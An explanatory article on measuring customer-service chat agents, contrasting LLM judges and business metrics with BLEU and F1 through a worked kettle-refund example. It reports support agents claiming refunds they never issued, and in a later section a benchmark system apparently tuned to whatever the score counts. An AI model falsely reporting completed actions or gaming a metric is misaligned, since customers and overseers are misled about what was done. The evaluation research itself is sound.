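# Language models as judges of abstract goals such as customer experience, and why BLEU and F1 cannot measure them

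## What it means for a conversation to succeed

Many companies now use chat agents built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for part of their customer service, and they need to know whether those agents' conversations succeed. One way to tell is to use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score, label or compare texts or conversations. Companies want one because it can apply the same written criteria to every conversation, while human reviewers read only a sample. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) estimates the cost at a few cents per transcript. Older automatic scores such as BLEU and F1 count the words a reply shares with an answer someone wrote beforehand, but an agent can solve a customer's problem in almost any words.

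For example, a customer receives a cracked kettle from an online shop, opens the shop's chat window, describes the damage and asks for the 40 dollars back. The agent replies politely and asks for the order number. It can issue a refund through a tool call, which is a command sent to the shop's payment software. Afterwards, the payment records will either contain a 40-dollar refund or not, whatever the agent wrote in the chat.

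People use the word "success" for three different things. The first is the verified outcome, which comes from a record such as a payment entry and not from anyone's opinion. The second is the customer's own report, usually a rating in a survey that pops up as the chat closes. The third is a later verdict based on the transcript, given by either an LLM judge or a human rater, meaning a person other than the customer.

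The customer's rating, a human rater's score and the shop's records can all disagree about whether a conversation succeeded. Suppose the agent asks for the order number twice, apologises, and writes that it has refunded the 40 dollars. The customer rates the chat five out of five, but the tool call failed and the records contain no refund. A human rater who sees only the transcript doesn't know about the failed call either, but gives the conversation a three because the agent repeated a question and never said when the money would arrive. A week later the customer may well want to change the rating because the refund hasn't arrived, but the survey has closed.

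AI support agents are known to claim they have issued refunds when they haven't. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 500 simulated support tasks at Dialpad, a business phone company. They had LLM judges flag any "hallucinated action", a claim to have done something that no successful tool call supports. A flagged conversation could not pass, however good the rest of it was.

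Customers and readers of transcripts also disagree about real conversations. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, compared customers' ratings of support chats at a consumer-goods firm with satisfaction scores that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 estimated from the transcripts. When one customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack, the assistant kept offering general guidance. The customer rated that chat a one, while the model estimated a four. Another customer's order had arrived with an item missing, and the assistant took down the details but couldn't fix the problem. That customer gave a five, while the model estimated a two. Satisfaction can also differ from the verified outcome. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, 57.5% of the conversations that human raters judged satisfying had failed the customer's task.

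The verified outcome cannot replace the other two, because a record can only be used to check a result that someone has already defined as correct. If the customer dropped the kettle and the shop's policy excludes breakages, the record should show no refund, and a 40-dollar payment is a mistake even if it pleases the customer. Such mistakes are plausible. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,500 simulated complaints and found that agents often offered compensation before they had understood what had gone wrong.

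A log of completed steps also doesn't show that the issue was resolved. In tests by Laskar and colleagues, the small model Ministral 8B passed an automatic check on 86.8% of conversations, roughly meaning that it had called the required tools and ended the conversation. LLM judges that also considered whether the agent had completed the task and followed the procedure passed 10.8% on average. Some of those judges may have been too harsh, but even the most lenient of the five passed only 17%.

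### Customer experience as a construct

Customer experience is an abstract criterion, a standard of success that no single observable fact settles. A database entry can show whether the shop paid, but not whether the customer had a good experience. Social scientists have long had to measure things like this, including socioeconomic status and democracy, and they call the thing a score is meant to measure a construct. A 4 on a survey form, for example, is a score meant to measure the construct of customer experience. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes constructs as abstractions that nobody can observe directly, so researchers have to link them to observable data through a model that involves assumptions.

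Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a measurement scheme from the social sciences. A researcher starts with a broad idea, narrows it to an explicit definition, builds an instrument to fit the definition, and uses the instrument to produce scores. The kettle shop might start with "customer experience", narrow it to "the customer gets what the policy allows, without asking twice, from a polite agent", write a survey question or a judge's instructions to match, and get a score of 4. If two managers disagree about whether a polite refusal can be a good experience, they disagree about the definition, and a better survey won't settle that. Even if they agree, they have no directly observable, universally accepted label to check the scores against. That makes a score's validity (whether it measures what it is meant to measure) much harder to establish than its reliability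 (whether repeating the measurement gives the same answer).

Language model benchmarks often measure things that have contested definitions or several parts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 published benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Among the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition and 61.2% treated it as a composite of several parts. The paper recommends measuring the parts of a composite separately.

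Customer experience also has several parts. In the kettle case, they include whether the problem was resolved, how much effort the customer had to make, the agent's tone, and whether the customer would trust the shop's next promise. A conversation can go well in some of these respects and badly in others, as when a charming agent takes an hour and asks for the same photograph three times.

Researchers and companies divide customer experience into different parts. Ng and colleagues use three criteria from research on fairness in complaint handling: how the agent treats the customer, how the process runs, and whether the remedy suits the harm. A judge scores each from 1 to 5, and the overall score is the unweighted average. Hong and Potteiger have the model give an overall score, then separate scores for the agent, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort. Fin, an AI support agent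 from the software company Intercom, comes with a "Customer Experience Score" that combines resolution, customer sentiment and service quality, according to Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT*. None of these includes a separate score for trust, perhaps because trust mostly becomes apparent after the transcript ends.

The overall score depends on which qualities are combined and how they are weighted. On retail complaints in the study by Ng and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 4.02 for the remedy but 3.53 for its treatment of the customer, and every model tested scored higher on the remedy than on treatment or process. GPT-5's average of 3.73 does not show this difference. It also gives courtesy the same weight as the remedy, and a customer who is 40 dollars short might disagree with that weighting.

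### How closely two scores move together

Scoring the parts of an abstract goal such as customer experience separately is useful only if they don't always rise and fall together. The usual way to check is with a correlation coefficient, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. The standard version multiplies each conversation's differences from the average on the two scores, averages those products over all the conversations, and divides the result by both scores' standard deviations, which measure how widely each score varies. If the conversations are plotted by their two scores, a result of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, -1 means that they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship. A common variant, Spearman's, ranks the conversations on each score and does the same calculation on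 the ranks. This suits ratings from 1 to 5, where the step from 1 to 2 needn't equal the step from 4 to 5.

Hong and Potteiger report a Spearman correlation of 0.65 between their model's overall satisfaction score and the rating the customer gave in the chat. The model's estimate of the customer's effort correlated with that rating at -0.54, negative because people who have to work harder tend to be less happy. The model's own scores correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.94 for overall satisfaction and outcome and 0.84 for agent and outcome. Part of this is surely real, since a contact that goes well tends to go well in every respect, but part may come from having one model fill in all the scores from one reading of the transcript. The study's design can't separate the two. In 4.8% of conversations the model gave the agent a high score and the product a low one, a difference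 that matters to a shop. In one of these, it gave the agent a five and the product a one after a customer who had bought a pet product for over 20 years reported that the latest purchase had made the animal very sick.

Correlation doesn't measure whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. A judge who scored every conversation exactly one point below the customer would have a perfect correlation of 1 but never give the right number. A judge can also come close to most ratings with a much lower correlation. On a smaller set of 81 cases with a longer survey, Hong and Potteiger's model came within one point of the customer's overall rating 94% of the time, although the correlation was only 0.54. When most ratings are close together, a judge can easily come near them but still struggle to put them in the right order.

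### The measures businesses use

The most familiar business measure is customer satisfaction (CSAT). After the conversation, the company asks a question such as "Were you satisfied with the help you received?" The customer answers on a scale, often from 1 to 5, and the company usually reports the share of fours and fives. CSAT measures how the customer felt when answering, so it misses anything the customer didn't yet know, such as that a refund never went through. It also excludes everyone who didn't answer.

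Most customers leave no rating. Among companies using its CSAT surveys, Fin found that 39% of conversations included a survey and customers answered 21% of those surveys, so only about 8% of conversations received a rating. Hong and Potteiger found ratings on 537 of 8,880 conversations, or 6%. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. Hong and Potteiger's model estimated average satisfaction at 3.62 in the conversations with a rating and 2.91 in the rest. It is believable that customers who left ratings were more satisfied, but the size of the gap is less certain because the researchers could check the model only against customers who had replied. Fin saw a similar bias in conversations with human staff but no sign of it in conversations that its AI agent handled alone, so the bias may not be universal. Both sets of figures come from companies that sell AI scoring of transcripts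 and so have an interest in making surveys look poor.

Net Promoter Score, or NPS, asks for something broader. Customers say on a scale from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the company or product to a friend. Those who answer 9 or 10 count as promoters, 7 or 8 as passives, and 6 or lower as detractors. Many support departments use a version called transactional NPS, or tNPS, which puts the question immediately after a support contact. The formula is the same:

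tNPS = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

The result runs from -100 to 100. If 100 customers reply, 50 of them promoters and 25 detractors, the tNPS is 25. It would also be 25 with 25 promoters, 75 passives and no detractors. A customer who answers 6 counts the same as one who answers 0. Even straight after a chat, a customer's answer about recommending the shop reflects prices, delivery and the kettle itself as well as the agent's work.

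Self-service rate (SSR) measures automation. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026), which describes AI agents at the digital bank Nubank, defines it as the fraction of support needs that automated channels resolve without passing the customer to a person. SSR does not measure tone or effort, and it depends heavily on how a company decides that a need is resolved. A shop that treated every conversation without a transfer as resolved would count the kettle customer's unpaid refund as a success.

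Gupta and colleagues also point out that a company can usually raise tNPS by giving up some SSR, for instance by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to human staff. Suppose the agent handled all 100 customers in the earlier example, where tNPS was 25, for an SSR of 100%. Thirty of them had difficult cases, and these thirty included 5 of the promoters and 15 of the detractors. If the shop now sends those thirty to its staff immediately, the agent keeps 70 customers, with 45 promoters and 10 detractors. Its tNPS doubles to 50 and SSR falls to 70%, although the agent itself has not improved. The higher score is also no evidence that the thirty are better off with a person, though they may well be.

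A rise in both tNPS and SSR is therefore much better evidence than a rise in only one. Nubank's card-delivery agent gained 37 percentage points of tNPS and 29 of SSR over earlier versions, and sorting alone would be unlikely to produce both gains. Its product-explanation agent gained 12.3 points of tNPS but lost 1.5 of SSR, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to temporary technical failures. Sorting also distorts comparisons between AI agents and people. Fin scored its AI agent above human staff, but declined to treat the difference as reliable because the staff get the messier cases.

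## How BLEU and F1 are calculated

Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU score a reply by the words or word sequences it shares with an answer written beforehand, called the reference text. Token F1, one version of F1, works the same way, and so does ROUGE. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2023) describes ROUGE as a common overlap metric for summaries. A shop doesn't need a reference text to run a satisfaction survey or count transfers to human staff.

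Suppose the kettle shop tests two versions of its chat agent on the refund case. The reference text is "your refund of 40 dollars has been issued", and the two versions reply:

- Reply A: "your refund of 40 dollars has not been issued"
- Reply B: "i have sent the money back to your card"

Suppose also that both replies are true. The version that wrote reply A failed to make the payment and the version that wrote reply B made it, so the shop wants B to score well above A.

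### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 as a quick way to score machine translations against human translations. Researchers could easily rerun it after every change to a system, and it became the main metric in their field. Developers of chat systems later adopted it. Liu, Zhou and Wilson (2021) point out in *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* that word-overlap metrics such as BLEU are simple and easy to deploy. The organisers of many dialogue competitions chose these metrics as standard measures.

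BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Your refund" is a 2-gram and "your refund of" is a 3-gram. For each length from one to four words, a program calculates the precision, which is the fraction of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Precision is written p₁ for single words, p₂ for pairs and so on. Under a rule called clipping, each n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "refund" once, the reply "refund refund refund refund" has a single-word precision of 1/4 with clipping and 4/4 without it.

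| Length of n-gram | Precision of reply A | Precision of reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| 2 words | 6/8 | 0/8 |
| 3 words | 4/7 | 0/7 |
| 4 words | 3/6 | 0/6 |

Only one word in Reply A, "not", is missing from the reference. Because of that word, two of the pairs, three of the 3-grams and three of the 4-grams also fail to match. Reply B shares only the word "your" with the reference.

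Precision alone would favour very short replies. The fragment "your refund of 40" has a precision of 1 at every length, although it stops before the customer learns what happened to the refund. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the number of words in the reply (c) and in the reference (r):

BP = 1 if c > r

BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

The fragment is half as long as the reference, so its penalty is e^(1 − 2), or 0.37. Replies A and B have nine words each and the reference has eight, so their length doesn't lower their scores.

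The final score is the brevity penalty times the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For reply A this gives (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 3/6)^(1/4), or about 0.66. For reply B the product contains zeros, so the score is 0. The version that failed to pay gets 0.66 out of a possible 1, and the version that paid gets the lowest score there is. (This is BLEU-4, named after the longest n-gram. Researchers virtually always use four.)

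Reply B scores zero partly because it was scored as a single sentence. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, adding up the matches and the totals for all the sentences before dividing. Post (2018) notes in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that zero counts are then rare. If replies A and B made up the whole test set, the precisions would be 9/18, 6/16, 4/14 and 3/12, and the BLEU score would be 0.34. For single sentences, researchers can use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values. Chen and Cherry (2014) compare several ways to do this in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. A simple method adds 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction except the single-word precision. This raises reply B's score from 0 to 0.12, but it also raises reply A's to 0.70.

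Post's main complaint is that people treat BLEU as a single score, when it depends on settings that papers often leave out. One of these is how the program splits text into words. If it leaves a full stop attached to "issued", the word no longer matches "issued" without one. Post scored the same translations under several common settings and found differences of up to 1.8 points on a scale of 100, larger than many of the improvements researchers were reporting. With the paper, Post released SacreBLEU, a tool that processes the reference in a standard way and prints the settings alongside the score.

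The number of references affects the score even more. An English-to-Finnish system in Post's paper scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. The change can be much larger for a single reply. If the kettle shop adds "we have sent the money back to your card" as a second reference, reply B's score rises from 0 to 0.86, while reply A's stays at 0.66. But to help every good reply this way, the shop would have to guess how each one might be worded.

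### Token F1

F1 is older than BLEU and comes from document search. *Evaluation*, a chapter of Van Rijsbergen's (1979) textbook on information retrieval, explains the two measures F1 is based on. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that are retrieved. The chapter also cites a 1966 list of six things to measure in a search system, including the user's effort and the wait for an answer. Precision and recall were the two that measured "effectiveness", and the field assumed that a more effective system would satisfy its users more.

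A useless search can do perfectly on one of the two. If 10 documents out of 1,000 are relevant, a search that returns all 1,000 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. An ordinary average of the two would be about 0.5. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays much closer to the lower number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it comes to 0.02. The "1" means that precision and recall carry equal weight, and other versions of the formula weight one more heavily. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace the formula to van Rijsbergen's book and the name to a 1992 conference on extracting information from text, where someone had apparently mistaken a different function called F in the book for this one. They also find little theoretical reason to prefer the harmonic mean to, say, the geometric mean.

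Token F1 applies the same formula to words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used token F1 to score answers to more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, where each correct answer is a short stretch of the article. Its scoring ignores word order, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several reference answers, only the best match counts.

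Token F1 is a sensible way to give partial credit for short answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention one person answering "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", which are more or less the same answer. An exact-match test would give 0, while token F1 gives 0.67. When the researchers scored people's answers against other people's, 77.0% matched exactly, but the average token F1 was 86.8%.

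Eight of reply A's nine words are in the shop's original reference, and all eight of the reference's words are in reply A. That makes precision 8/9, recall 1 and token F1 0.94. Reply B has a precision of 1/9 and a recall of 1/8, so its token F1 is 0.12. (Dropping "the", as SQuAD's rules require, would make it 0.125.)

| Text | BLEU-4, unsmoothed | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A (refund not paid) | 0.66 | 0.94 |
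| Reply B (refund paid) | 0 | 0.12 |
| "your refund of 40" | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| The reference with its words in reverse order | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show how the metrics differ. Token F1 needs no brevity penalty because a reply that leaves out half the reference has a recall of only 0.5. But it gives a perfect score to the reference with its words in reverse order, which is gibberish, while BLEU gives 0 because none of the longer n-grams match.

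### Classification F1

Classification F1 uses the same formula to compare labels. Suppose human raters and an LLM judge each mark 100 of the kettle shop's conversations as resolved or unresolved:

| | Judge: resolved | Judge: unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters: resolved | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Human raters: unresolved | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The shop first has to choose one label as the "positive" one. If it chooses "resolved", there are 76 true positives (TP), where both say resolved. There are 10 false positives (FP), where only the judge does, and 4 false negatives (FN), where only the human raters do. In terms of these counts, the formula becomes:

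F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

The result is 152/166, or 0.92. It measures how well the judge's labels match the human labels over the whole batch. It doesn't measure how well any one conversation went, because a person or a model has to label the conversations before F1 can be calculated. Two papers can both report "F1" on customer chats even though one compares the words of replies and the other tests a judge.

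The judge scored 0.92 even though it missed half of the 20 failures. If the shop makes "unresolved" the positive label, the same table gives an F1 of 20/34, or 0.59. A judge that marked all 100 conversations as resolved would find no failures but still get an F1 of 0.89 with "resolved" as the positive label.

This happens because the F1 formula leaves out true negatives, which here are the 10 conversations that both the judge and the human raters marked as unresolved. Leaving them out made sense for document search, where it doesn't matter how many irrelevant documents a search correctly excluded. Christen and colleagues conclude that F1 suits a classification problem only when the negative class is of no interest. A shop checking on its chat agent is probably most interested in the unresolved conversations.

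F1 can also be higher for the worse judge when one label is rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges at Meta that looked for rule violations in 1,000 samples, 83 of which were violations. The stricter judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the more lenient one caught 47 and raised 69. With violations as the positive label, F1 is slightly higher for the lenient judge (0.47) than for the strict one (0.45).

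Collot and colleagues argue that the strict judge is better for comparing AI models. On average, the gap a judge reports between two models' violation rates is the true gap multiplied by a factor, which is the share of violations the judge catches minus the share of acceptable replies it wrongly flags. This factor is 0.61 for the strict judge and 0.49 for the lenient one. If the true gap is 10 percentage points, the strict judge will report 6.1 points on average and the lenient judge 4.9, which is harder to tell from chance because it is smaller.

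They recommend balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the share of violations a judge catches and the share of acceptable replies it passes. The strict judge scores higher on this measure, 0.81 to 0.75. The judge in the kettle shop's table scores 0.73, and one that marks everything as resolved scores 0.5, no better than guessing. In 100,000 simulated choices between three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 62% for F1.

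The argument assumes that a judge makes the same kinds of error on every model's replies, which Collot and colleagues acknowledge may be false. It also covers only comparisons between models, and a judge can have other uses. For example, the strict judge flagged 196 samples and the lenient one 116, so a company whose staff had to read every flagged conversation might reasonably choose the lenient judge.

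### Where word overlap still works

Word overlap is more useful as an average over many sentences than as a score for one. A good translation can lose points for using different words from the reference, as reply B does. Over thousands of sentences this happens to every system, so much of the loss should cancel out when researchers compare two of them. Post acknowledges that BLEU has many weaknesses but still considers it a boon to translation research, where it helped guide about fifteen years of improvement alongside larger human evaluations. The losses won't cancel out if one system's usual wording is closer to that of the references. If the kettle shop took its references from its old agent's replies, a new agent that used the same phrases would have an unfair advantage.

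Overlap can also work when there are few correct ways to answer. Shen and colleagues cite extractive summaries, which consist of whole sentences copied from the source, so two good summaries are likely to have sentences in common. A shop could use token F1 for factual questions, such as how long a customer has to return a kettle. But if the correct answer is "30 days", the answer "13 days" scores 0.5, so a test for exact matches would be safer.

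*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that LLMs did well at scoring whole translation systems, but standard metrics that used a reference translation did better on individual segments. Some reference-based metrics compare meanings instead of matching words, so the result is better evidence for using references than for counting shared words.

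Conversation usually allows a much wider range of acceptable responses than translation does. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) point out in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* that an open-ended chat allows so many appropriate replies that comparing them with references unfairly penalises many good ones.

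## Why word overlap cannot show that a goal was reached

In the refund example, BLEU and token F1 both gave a far higher score to the version of the agent that failed to pay than to the version that paid. The general argument that word overlap cannot show whether a conversation reached its goal has five premises:

1. Many good replies share few words with the reference.
2. Changing one word can turn a good outcome into a bad one.
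3. The metric scores one reply at a time, but the goal belongs to the whole conversation.
4. The outcome can lie outside the text, for example in a payment record.
5. Live conversations have no reference.

Each of the five premises is a separate problem, so anyone defending word overlap has to answer them all. One remedy is to write several references for each reply. Another is to use an embedding metric such as BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling. A third is to average scores over a large corpus so that errors on single replies cancel out.

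| Problem | Several references | Embedding metrics | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies share few words with the reference | Helps partly | Helps partly | Helps partly |
| One word can reverse the outcome | No help | Little help | No help |
| The goal belongs to the whole conversation | No help | No help | Helps a little |
| The outcome can lie outside the text | No help | No help | No help |
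| Live conversations have no reference | No help | No help | Helps partly |

### Good replies with different words

*A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser, 2017) gives the example of a user asking a chatbot whether it has read Murakami's new novel. The reference reply is "no", followed by a question about the book. An equally good reply is "yes", followed by an opinion of it. These replies differ in meaning as well as wording, so even a perfect paraphrase test would score the second one lower. Customer service has the same problem. When the kettle customer reports the damage, the agent could reasonably start by asking for the order number or for a photo of the crack.

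Researchers had used BLEU on chat systems since at least 2011, with little evidence that it matched people's opinions of the replies. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested this with 25 volunteers from a computer science department. The volunteers read 20 Twitter conversations and 20 technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation came with five possible next replies: one picked at random, three from different models and one written by a person. The volunteers rated how reasonable each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5.

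The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed poorly with the others, then split the rest into two random halves. The halves' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so people largely agreed on which replies were good. BLEU-4's Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.34 on Twitter and 0.12 on Ubuntu. With only 100 replies in each set, a correlation of 0.12 could easily be due to chance. Ubuntu is closer to customer support than Twitter is. The researchers suspected that word overlap did worse on Ubuntu because correct answers contained technical words that the models rarely produced.

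Even the Twitter result was mostly an artefact. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017), some of the same researchers re-examined the data. Every message began with a speaker marker, which had helped unrelated replies to match. Without the markers, none of the overlap metrics correlated significantly with the ratings.

Lowe and colleagues also collected a much larger set of 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations, each rated by one crowd worker. The Spearman correlations from both studies were:

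| Metric | Twitter, 2016 | Same data without speaker markers | Ubuntu, 2016 | Twitter, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Noise in a single person's ratings lowers any correlation with them, but it can't explain results this low, because a neural network that the researchers trained to predict the ratings reached a correlation of 0.43 on 616 replies it had not trained on. The raters gave 237 of those replies a four or a five, but BLEU-2 and ROUGE both put 146 of the 237 near the bottom of the scale.

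Using more references helps to some extent. Liu and colleagues noted in 2016 that an earlier metric, deltaBLEU, had reached a weak to moderate correlation with human judgments on Twitter data by using several references that people had rated for quality. Ordinary BLEU did not correlate strongly even with several references. Liu and colleagues expected that overlap metrics would need too many references.

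### One word that changes the outcome

Reply A, which only added "not" to the reference, had a token F1 of 0.94. With a reference of n words, the same change leaves a recall of 1 and a precision of n/(n + 1), which gives:

F1 = 2n / (2n + 1)

A reply that adds one word to a 50-word reference has an F1 of 0.99. The penalty for the extra word shrinks as the reply gets longer, but the customer is still owed 40 dollars. Adding more references doesn't fix this, because the reply still closely matches the original one.

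Embedding metrics don't solve this either. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, calculated so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. BERTScore gets its embeddings from a language model called BERT, pairs each word in the reply with the most similar word in the reference (and vice versa), and averages the similarities. It penalizes paraphrases less than word overlap does, since "money back" can partly match "refund". But words with opposite meanings, such as "approved" and "declined", also occur in similar contexts, so they can partly match too.

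The 2021 study of search assistants by Liu and colleagues (a different Liu from the 2016 study) describes three answers that differed clearly in quality but had nearly equal BERTScores, partly because the embeddings of "green" and "red" are both close to that of "color". BLEU-2 ranked the answers correctly. Across the study's test collections, embedding metrics were generally worse than overlap metrics at predicting which of two replies a user would prefer.

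Older embedding metrics could give high scores to very bad replies. In one of the Twitter conversations from 2016, someone wrote that they had never felt sadder and offered to tell the story. In the reference reply, a friend was happy to listen. A model's reply included the words "i'm just so happy for you", and the embedding metrics scored it highly. Liu and colleagues concluded that these metrics mostly measure whether a reply is on topic. BERTScore should do somewhat better because its embeddings also depend on the surrounding words, but it could still give a high score to a reply that says the refund has not been issued, because that reply is on topic.

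A better fix is to check the important facts separately, such as the amount and whether the payment went through. The overlap score then adds little, because those checks already measure whether the goal was reached.

### Averaging over many replies

In translation, BLEU's original study found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and human scores when both were averaged for each of five systems. Lowe and colleagues made the same comparison for chat, using replies from three models and one human. The correlation was 0.31 for BLEU-2 and −0.54 for BLEU-4, but four data points are too few for either figure to be reliable.

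In 2022, Ji and colleagues compared ten systems by testing five models with and without a "persona", a few sentences describing a character for the model to play. Crowd workers chatted with the systems and rated each conversation on seven criteria, including how interesting, fluent and repetitive it was. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the systems' average ratings correlated at 0.97 with those from the first run. BLEU-4 correlated with the human ratings at −0.88, so systems with higher BLEU scores tended to get lower ratings from people. ROUGE-L correlated with the human ratings at −0.80.

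These results don't show that a shop could pick the best agent by choosing the lowest BLEU score. The sample is small, and its ten systems are not independent because they are five models tested twice. The BLEU scores also came from a stored set of test conversations, while the ratings came from live chats. The four lowest-rated systems were the two models that compose replies word by word, each tested twice, while the other six systems choose from existing replies. If composing replies tends to raise overlap and lower quality, that difference could account for most of the correlation.

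Still, the result is a serious problem for the averaging defence. If overlap consistently favours one kind of system, a larger test set makes the ranking more precise but does not correct it.

### Conversations with a task

Open-ended chat is a hard test for word overlap, but a customer who wants a refund has a much narrower aim. The closest research benchmark to this kind of conversation is MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains and similar topics. In each one, a crowd worker had a goal, such as booking a table, and another played the system, whose replies serve as the references.

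Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, explain the benchmark's three automatic scores. The inform rate is the share of conversations in which the last place or train the system offered on each topic met the user's requirements. The success rate is the share in which the system also mentioned everything the user had asked for, such as a phone number. BLEU is there to measure fluency. Researchers often add the three together, using a formula given in *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022):

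Combined score = BLEU + 0.5 × (inform rate + success rate)

One point of BLEU is therefore worth two percentage points of success. A system that fails two more users in every hundred can make up for it by matching the reference wording closely enough to gain one BLEU point. *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a system that beat an older one by 1.3 points on inform rate and 3.3 on success rate but scored 0.9 lower on BLEU. The lower BLEU score cancelled about 40% of the gain from the other two.

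When Nekvinda and Dušek scored 13 systems under the same conditions, BLEU and success rate often ranked them differently. The system with the lowest BLEU score (10.8) had the highest success rate (93.5%), while the one with the highest BLEU score (20.7) had a success rate of 79.4%. Researchers replace names and other details with placeholders before scoring, and the style of placeholder changed a system's BLEU score by up to 2 points, which count as much as 4 points of success in the combined score, and sometimes changed the ranking.

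The success rate isn't a verified outcome either. The human-written replies in MultiWOZ had a success rate of 90.9%, lower than the best system's. That system's language was repetitive, with 708 different three-word sequences compared with 25,212 in the human replies, so it had probably learned to mention whatever the score counts. The benchmark's original database also has no information about booking availability.

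*DORA* (2021), another system tested on MultiWOZ, puts success above BLEU, on the grounds that the people who wrote the reference replies may not have found the best way to reach the user's goal.

A more basic problem is that the user's side of a stored conversation is fixed. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user looking for an Indian restaurant. Originally, the system asks about price and the user answers "Expensive would be great." If a new system sensibly asks about the area instead, the user still gives the same answer. The new system loses points for its question and then has to continue a conversation that no longer makes sense.

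One system in Cheng and colleagues' study had an average BLEU score of 19.47, but 4,686 of its 7,372 replies scored below 1. They see this as a sign of such mismatches, although ordinary differences in wording would also produce many scores near zero. When they replaced the stored user with a simulated one that responded to the system's replies, the same system's success rate rose from 85.4% to 91.0%, and a different system came first.

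### BLEU against success in whole conversations

Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, tested whether BLEU predicts a system's success in whole conversations. They built 16 systems from different components and gave each the same 1,000 goals to complete with simulated users. For each goal, a system had 20 turns to meet all the user's requirements and provide everything the user asked for.

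Two of the systems differed only in the component that turns a planned message into a sentence. One used a neural network to write the sentence, and the other picked a suitable sentence from the MultiWOZ conversations:

| Sentence component | BLEU | Success with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 51.6 | 43.0% |
| Sentences from MultiWOZ | 33.1 | 80.9% |

This is a good test because the 2016 paper by Liu and colleagues had suggested that BLEU might work better for this task, since there are fewer good ways to word a reply once its content is fixed. They had given the same neural network as an example. One weakness of the comparison is that the simulated user was also built from MultiWOZ, which may have made sentences from MultiWOZ easier for it to interpret. The researchers did not test the neural network version with people.

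They did test five of the other systems with people, hiring 100 crowd workers for each. The system that used stored sentences succeeded 62% of the time, down from 80.9% with simulated users. Another system used a component called LaRL, which succeeded 79.2% of the time on stored conversations. The complete system succeeded 47.7% of the time with simulated users and 23% with people. Part of the drop from 79.2% to 47.7% is expected, because LaRL received correct information at every turn in the test on stored conversations, while in the complete system it also received other components' mistakes. Still, a company that relied on the 79.2% would greatly overestimate how often the system succeeds with people.

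Of the 13 papers that Nekvinda and Dušek examined, only two included human evaluations of full conversations. Four included human ratings of individual replies, and seven reported only the three automatic scores.

The scores for individual replies can be combined into one for the conversation, but a simple average can hide the reply that matters. If nine of the kettle agent's ten replies match their references exactly and the tenth is reply A, the average BLEU score is 0.97. The 2021 search study by Liu and colleagues had more success with formulas adapted from research on web search sessions. Scores from these formulas agreed moderately with users' satisfaction, and the formula that worked best took the highest relevance score in the session. That may be reasonable for search, where one good answer can be enough, but a refund conversation can contain an excellent reply and still end without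 a refund.

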